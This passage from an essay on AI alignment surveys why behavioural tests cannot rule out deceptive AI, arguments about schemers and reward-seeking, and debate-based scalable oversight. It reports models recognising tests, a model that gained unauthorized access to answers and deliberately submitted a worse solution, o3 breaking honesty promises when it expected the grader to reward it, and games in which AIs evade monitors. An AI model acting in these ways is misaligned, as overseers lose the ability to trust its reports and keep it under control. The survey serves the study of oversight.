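Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists say that people can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless, since God may have reasons they can't understand. Bostrom likewise says that people can't conclude that an AI is benevolent just because it seems benevolent. Danaher thinks it isn't obvious from Bostrom's work that any amount of good behaviour would be enough to show that an AI is benevolent.

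Good behaviour in tests is evidence that an AI is safe only to the extent that deceptive AIs make mistakes. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new AI is deceptive, and it then passes 3,000 tests. If a deceptive AI would give itself away in one test out of a thousand, only about 5% of deceptive AIs would pass them all, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. If a deceptive AI would never give itself away, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

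### What a test can't tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned the case of the flawless deceiver into a theorem. An evaluation protocol $E$ is a finite procedure that puts an AI in a limited set of situations and records the inputs and outputs. The AI chooses each action using the interaction so far and a cue $z$, which can be anything it observes that is correlated with being tested, such as a phrase in its instructions. It doesn't have to understand what the cue means. Write $P_\theta(D)$ for the probability that an AI of type $\theta$ produces the record $D$. The types that the test can't distinguish from $\theta$ are

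$$\mathcal{I}(E,\theta) = \{\theta' : P_{\theta'}(D) = P_{\theta}(D)\ \text{for every record } D\}.$$

The argument is short:

1. Take one AI that is safe everywhere, and another that acts the same way in every situation the test includes, given the cues present there, but behaves badly somewhere else.
2. At each step of the test, both AIs choose each action with the same probability, so any complete record is equally likely to come from either.
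3. A score or verdict depends only on the record. Whatever rule the testers use, the two AIs pass equally often.
4. The testers can't tell which AI they have, and repeating the test doesn't help.

The proof is correct but assumes most of what it concludes, because one of its premises is that a pair like the one in step 1 exists. Such a pair does exist in any flexible class of systems, since a finite test always leaves some situations out, and an AI could behave differently in those without any cue. The claim that tests can't rule out deception therefore held, but in a form that applies equally to lifts. People trust a tested lift because they have good reason to think it works the same way whether or not an inspector is present, and they don't have that reason with an AI that responds to cues.

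Santos-Grueiro's first illustration is a simulated grid with a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails always lined the bridge in the 1,000 test layouts, but appeared only half the time in "real use". A careful agent always took the safe path. A switching agent took it only when it saw enough guardrails, and otherwise took a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the switching agent 0.008%. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the switching agent 48.4%.

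In the other experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples to print "refuse" when its instructions said it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said it was deployed. On new prompts it printed the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It printed no valid label in two thirds of cases, and 959 of the 960 labels it did print were "refuse".

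Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of this training as evidence against the hope that such switches are too complicated for networks to learn. But the training examples rewarded the switch directly, so we learn little from the experiment about whether ordinary training would produce one. The failure with reworded instructions also suggests that the model had learned to react to particular sentences, not to tests in general.

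### How well can an AI recognize a test?

A further result in the same paper limits how differently an AI can behave in tests and in real use:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}.$$

$V$ is the largest possible difference between the probability of some behaviour in tests and in real use. $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information between the cue and the situation, which measures how much the cue reveals about whether the AI is being tested. Suppose tests and real use are equally common and a simple cue identifies the situation correctly 55% of the time. The bound on $V$ is then about 0.10, so an AI that misbehaves in 1% of tests misbehaves in at most 11% of real cases. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the bound is 0.86 and gives almost no protection.

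Testers can therefore aim to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. But a low bound is less reassuring when one act could be disastrous, because an AI could behave well by default and wait for an occasion that no tester could have faked. If such occasions make up one real case in 10,000, the cue that marks them gives the AI almost no information on average, but a million cases would contain about a hundred of them.

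Current models recognize some tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, including some from system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their work to it. In the researchers' own trials, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's wishes and the users' as a test and sided with the users. Another model said it would choose the users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples don't indicate how common such reasoning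 is.

Many tests are also easy for models to recognize. Developers increasingly use AI auditors to probe new models. Rosu and Wang (2026) note in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that these auditors often produce unrealistic scenarios and largely fail against models that researchers have hardened against them. They trained a small auditor to find behaviours they had planted in other models' instructions. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the level of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. When trained with simpler rewards, the auditor had also learned to game them by manufacturing alarming findings.

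### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only testers who see just inputs and outputs. A tester who has the network's weights has everything that determines how it responds to a given input. The undecidability of program behaviour also doesn't apply to a network whose inputs are limited in length. A tester with the weights could therefore show in principle that such a network isn't merely pretending to be safe, but the enormous number of possible inputs makes this extremely hard in practice.

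Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a model's internal activity along with its actions. Testers could then distinguish two AIs that act alike throughout a test but compute their actions differently. On the lava grid, for example, the switching agent has to measure the guardrails and the careful one doesn't. Testers would also need to know which differences matter, because a safe AI may notice that it is being tested and not change how it acts. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for reliable guarantees. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in a model that no feasible test will reveal, in some cases even if the tester has the weights.

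### Counting schemers

None of this makes deception likely. A finite test also can't rule out possibilities that nobody worries about, such as an AI that will start answering every question in verse after a certain date.

The best-known argument that deception is likely comes from a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He uses "schemer" to mean an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal might find this worthwhile, while the goals of a non-schemer have to be of a more particular kind. If all of these goals would score equally well in training, and most of them belong to schemers, training seems likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relied mostly on a looser version of the argument, that because training could produce a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is some reason to rule it out.

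Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network must answer yes or no to each of 1,024 inputs and trains on 1,000 of them. There are $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, ways to fill in the other 24 answers, and fewer than one in a thousand of these get at least 20 right. By a counting argument, the network should therefore do badly on new inputs. In practice, networks usually do well on them, because training doesn't pick at random from all the ways of answering that fit the training data.

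The chance that an AI with full marks is a schemer depends on how the possible goals are weighted. Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and one honest goal would all earn full marks. If they are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. But training may favour simpler goals. If each extra bit in a goal's description halves its likelihood, and every scheming goal takes 5 bits more to describe than the honest one, the chance of a schemer is still 97%. If it takes 15 bits more, the chance is 3%. Nobody knows the right number of bits, or whether description length is the right measure. The theorems about power have the same difficulty, because what counts as "most goals" also depends on the weighting.

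Belrose and Pope's comparison defeats the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that the true weights favour honesty. Researchers spent decades finding methods that generalize well, and they could tell when they had succeeded by testing the network on new examples, but a competent schemer would also pass that test.

### From counting goals to studying training

The alternative to counting is to work out what training rewards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has moved in this direction. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, the organization made such tests its second priority, arguing that they cannot show what the next generation of models will do.

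Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test arguments about training that have so far been qualitative.

A simple formula gives an idea of how such theories work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. For a trait that each answer either shows or doesn't, and a simple learning rule, the equation becomes

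$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that show the trait, $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the average rewards with and without it, and $\eta$ is the speed of learning. A trait can spread even though nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that score well. A trait that never occurs can't spread at all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule to predict how a language model's behaviour will change. After fitting one constant on a single training run, its developers predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the real gains.

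For a perfect pretender, $r_1$ equals $r_0$, because it does exactly what an honest model would do. Training then gives no reason to expect pretenders to become more common, but it won't remove them either, so how common they are afterward depends on how common they were before. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise emphasizes the strategies a model starts with, since those that are already common can grow fastest.

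A model that simply wants a high score, by contrast, gains whenever the grader makes a mistake. Suppose this raises its average reward by 0.1, and $\eta$ is also 0.1. By the formula, reward-seeking would grow from one answer in a million to half of all answers in about 1,400 steps. If it started ten times rarer, it would need only about 230 more. In practice, behavior that rare might never appear in the answers sampled during training, in which case training couldn't reward it. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate however unlikely it is at the start, provided the training tasks are varied enough, because a habit suited to one task earns nothing on the others.

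Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a related reason to expect training to produce something other than a schemer. A schemer wants something other than what training selects for, and has to work out that behaving well in training will help it get that. An AI that directly wants whatever training selects for can skip this reasoning, so its motivation is simpler. This is evidence against Carlsmith's schemers, but not evidence for honest AIs. A model that wants high scores will also do well on safety tests, and it has no reason to follow its developers' wishes when it isn't being graded.

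### What reinforcement learning did to o3

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this motivation in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. A model motivated by the grade and one motivated by its developers' wishes act alike whenever the two agree, so the researchers needed cases where they conflict. Because stating a conflict in the prompt might have looked like a test, they trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents instead. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

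Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. These are the shares that broke the promise, in about 300 trials each:

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was honest mainly when it believed that honesty would score well, even though in those cases it also believed that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 became more inclined during training to follow the grader's preferences on matters such as quotation marks, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards whatever the grader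 wanted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The researchers changed what the model believed, which gave them information that no test of the original model's outputs could have provided. The method doesn't reveal why a model wants the grader's approval, so it can't distinguish a schemer from a model that values high scores for their own sake. The result also doesn't seem to hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the same experiment found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. The training of o3 may have been longer or more varied, which the theories predict would matter, but comparing two models can't separate that from their many other differences.

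## Can a weaker judge oversee a stronger system?

Changing a model's beliefs can reveal something about its goals. Overseers could also check each piece of a system's work before using it, which would help even if they never learned its goals. Many pessimists think such checks must fail against a superintelligence, because a weaker mind can't predict or check a stronger one.

Vinge is often credited with the argument that a person cannot predict every decision of a more intelligent system. In chess, for example, anyone who could always predict a champion program's next move could play as well as the program by making those moves. Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody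 can predict all its decisions.

### Predicting and checking

This proof is hard to fault apart from some vagueness about "intelligent", but it only covers predicting every decision. A beginner can't predict the chess program's moves but can predict that it will beat another beginner. Pessimists make the same kind of prediction when they say a superintelligence would escape by some route nobody can foresee. Such predictions help with control only if people know the system's goal, because expecting the system to achieve it is reassuring with a chess program but alarming with Vinge's prisoner.

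Checking an answer, like checking a proof, is often much easier than finding it. Factoring a number with hundreds of digits may be impossible in practice, but if someone proposes two factors, an ordinary computer can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. The proof about prediction doesn't rule out this kind of checking, but no quick calculation shows whether a legal contract is fair or an economic plan is wise.

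Clients have a similar problem with lawyers and surgeons whose work they can't assess. Economists call the client the principal and the expert the agent, and study what happens when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. Typically the agent collects a rent, such as extra pay or an easier job, and the principal puts up with it. The economist Robin Hanson cited this work as a reason to doubt that smarter agents would be disastrous. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed it in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that it offers little support to either side. The models rarely put a weak principal in charge of a much more capable agent, and their results tend to change when the set-up is altered slightly. They also usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which is in doubt with a superintelligence.

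### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have a precise model of a weak judge checking a strong expert, called an interactive proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes it as an exchange of messages between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak verifier. The verifier should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones, whatever the prover does.

A colour-blind judge can check a prover's claim that two balls have different colours. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. A run of 20 correct answers therefore convinces the judge that the colours differ.

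This works for very hard problems too. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a judge limited to polynomial time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single, all-powerful prover. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes finding perfect play in any game of limited length, which may take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

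A weaker judge can therefore sometimes check a much stronger system, but Shamir's judge needs an exact definition of the problem. If the question is whether a contract is fair, the standard is human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. Theorists instead treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult an oracle.

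### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) got around this obstacle by adding a second AI. The two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards only the winner. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But if another copy of the program plays the best reply and the two copies play to the end, the novice can count the score and see who won.

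Call the debaters Alice and Bob, and let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a finished debate about a question $q$, with 1 for yes. Any yes-or-no question in PSPACE has the form

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots\ \ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

Alice, who argues for "yes", chooses the statements marked $\exists$, and Bob chooses those marked $\forall$. The formula is true if Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge says yes. So if both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the right answer is yes. This lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge is a black box.

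Suppose Alice claims that a company's records contain exactly 3,000 fraudulent payments out of 1,048,576, and the true number is 2,999.

1. Alice has to state a number for each half of the records, say 1,500 and 1,500. The judge checks only that they add up to 3,000.
2. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong. Bob, who has counted, points to it.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again points to a part with a wrong number.
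4. Each round halves the number of payments in dispute. Because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, only one payment is left after 20 rounds. The judge examines it and sees that Alice's claim about it is false.

The judge has done 20 additions and looked at one payment. If Alice had told the truth, all of her numbers would have been right and Bob could not have won.

Irving and colleagues also tested the idea on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which six pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

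### Errors that neither side can find

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes. Bob can play optimally in the payments example because a computer can easily count a million payments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a case where he can't. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a number that fails this test is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one interval does, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knew a quick way to do that when the paper was written.

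Bob can only guess which half contains a factor. If Alice halves the range 20 times and only one of the final pieces contains a factor, he has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of finding it. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, but she doesn't need to.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the same problem after asking people to debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that an equally expert opponent couldn't locate. The honest debater could say only that some step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long honest argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

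Irving and colleagues had stated that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that experiments would have to settle whether it is. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which hides the difficulty by making every lie refutable. Later researchers have tried to prove similar results for debaters with limited power.

### Writing out every step

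In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one debater, Alice, has to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Her opponent, Bob, names one step as mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. Because the whole argument is written down, Bob can find an error by reading through it. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

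The main theorem allows for random variation in people's answers. At each step, Alice states how likely a person is to answer yes. In one example, Alice is an AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and she leaves out a study, claiming that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

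This version also requires that small errors don't add up too much. If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result must change by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, and in a long argument $K$ can be as large as the number of steps. Even with $K = 1$, the published protocol takes about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step, though constants in such proofs are usually far bigger than necessary.

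The bigger limitation is that somebody has to be able to write the argument out. An experienced physicist may know that an answer is right without being able to justify it in steps a layperson could follow, and the same may be true of an AI. Even when such a justification exists, it may be far too long to write. In the original form of debate, the debaters explored only one path through the argument, so nobody had to write out the whole thing.

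### Arguments that survive a few errors

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and others released in 2025 and revised in 2026, again lets Alice split a claim into subclaims without writing everything out. Bob now gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and gains only if she is right. The debate continues on that subclaim.

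In the factoring example, suppose there are ten intervals, one of which contains a factor. Bob says each of Alice's ten claims has a 10% chance of being false. If Alice picks a claim at random and insists it is true, she will be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from obfuscation.

However, Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 correct steps. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He has then rejected the conclusion completely, but his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain very little by correcting his probability for any one step.

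An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \ \le\ \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For the 100-step argument, $\rho$ is 100. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so $\rho$ is only 4. To deny this conclusion, Bob would have to give probabilities for the supporting studies that are off by an average of 25 percentage points, and Alice could gain from that.

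If an argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even though it is correct. This is the safer kind of error, since an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument. But the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy has to be tailored to Alice's. The bound on Bob's extra computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. An honest Alice can also count on an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 10$, that is about one four-millionth of the most Alice could win in the last round, which is a very weak training signal.

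The first version of the theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the revised paper.

These three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that too few errors would overturn the conclusion, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there.

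Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them:

1. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1.
2. Bob makes the total weight of all the subclaims as small as this allows. That total is $\rho$, the same number as in the definition of stability.
3. Bob picks a subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.
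4. If Alice's conclusion is false, the false answers are enough to overturn it, so they weigh at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a claim because 66 of them do. If most of them don't, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, and Bob will pick one of those at least 26% of the time. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single false answer could change the conclusion, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

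When the subclaims have their own subclaims, down to a depth of $d$, Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With 99 subclaims at each of five levels and $\rho = 4$, this bound is one in 1,024. About 3,070 debates would catch a liar 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

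The same formula shows how much the payments example depended on Bob's ability to count. The total is right only if the numbers for both halves are right, so $\rho$ is 2. If Bob picked halves at random, he might catch a lie only once in $2^{20}$ debates, which is no better than checking payments at random.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the questions at the bottom are all different, Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ answers from that black box. This count includes the answers Bob uses, which in practice would be predictions of what people would say. An AI can make a million such predictions with little compute, as Bob does with the payments, but it cannot make $2^{1000}$. To beat this limit, researchers would have to exploit some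 regularity in how people judge.

### Overseeing one AI without an opponent

Debate also assumes that the two AIs are equally capable and that one of them has a reason to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt this is realistic. Two copies of a superintelligence might cooperate to fool the judge, and a model that behaves well only during testing could argue honestly until an important question came up. They therefore went back to a single prover.

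Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, had already proved that this fails for some computations that consult a black box. Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if the result depends on many unpredictable answers from the black box all being right, the verifier has to check every one.

The solution is to require the computation to be robust, which Chen and colleagues define as giving the same output when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for robust computations, the verifier checks on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers however long the computation is, or around a hundred if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power, which is a weakness if the prover is a superintelligence. Other protocols in the paper need more checks but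 are secure against provers with unlimited computing power.

They also have a protocol that needs only one query and no robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a simple kind of algebraic function. Nobody has shown that human judgement can be put into this form, as a database can.

An alternative is to change what the oracle provides. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), each expert adds a digital signature to every answer. An AI can then prove that it used genuine answers without the verifier having to ask the experts again. This works for every computation and doesn't require an honest opponent or a robust argument. But the experts still have to answer every question once, so this saves time only for the verifier.

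Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. For example, an employer might want to check an AI's conclusion that a worker is fit for a job without seeing the worker's medical records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that such private checks are impossible in general without signatures, even with a debate and even if the verifier has plenty of time.

The pessimists' claim that a lesser mind can't check a greater one is false in general. It is true of some fragile arguments, where a few errors among a huge number of steps would change the conclusion and nobody can find them. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both say that people should distrust fragile arguments when the steps rely on fallible human judgement. That advice is sensible for deciding whether a drug works, but less helpful for a computer program or a mathematical proof, where a single error can ruin the result.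 However, a machine can check some programs and proofs without human judgement.

### When the judge is biased

All these protocols assume that people judge the individual steps well enough. Asking more people makes random mistakes manageable, but it doesn't help if they all tend to make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate can work if human judgement is wrong about some questions.

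*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) looked for a shared mistake of this kind, a tendency to believe an AI because it is usually right. 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. They knew the AI was usually but not always correct. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the AI. The AI's own first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to accept them without questioning it.

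Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers, which is roughly a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. It did make them more accurate when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing the AI's answer. Some also received a list the AI had written of points to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

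Recchia and colleagues didn't test a full debate, and they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. But people are prone to confirmation bias whichever model they use, and newer models give them better reasons to defer. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either did alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

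### Overseers 400 points behind

AIs could replace people as judges. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

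$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two ratings. If they are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating in a particular game from its general ability, which they measure with user ratings from the website Chatbot Arena. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing more to gain. The slope can differ between Guards and Houdinis. If it is steeper for Guards, oversight gets easier as models become more capable.

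Language models played four games. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge had to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looked for a flaw that another model had hidden in a program. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tried to escape from a monitor while a third model narrated.

The slopes varied a lot. Judges in Debate improved with general ability while debaters did not, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than auditors, but mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, though they were no better at hiding them.

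Engels and colleagues then calculated the best number of steps for a chain of overseers. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, for instance, the whole chain works only 59% of the time. These are the estimated success rates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Success with the best number of steps |
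|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows, and a superintelligence might be far more than 400 points ahead of any overseer people trust.

All four figures are extrapolated from the fitted lines, since no one ran a complete chain. The Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to play the part, and the games were much simpler than real oversight and didn't use the newer debate protocols. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how well the best possible oversight would work, but they show how much oversight would have to improve. Engels and colleagues compare the task to running a nuclear reactor, where the US limit on the risk of core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year.
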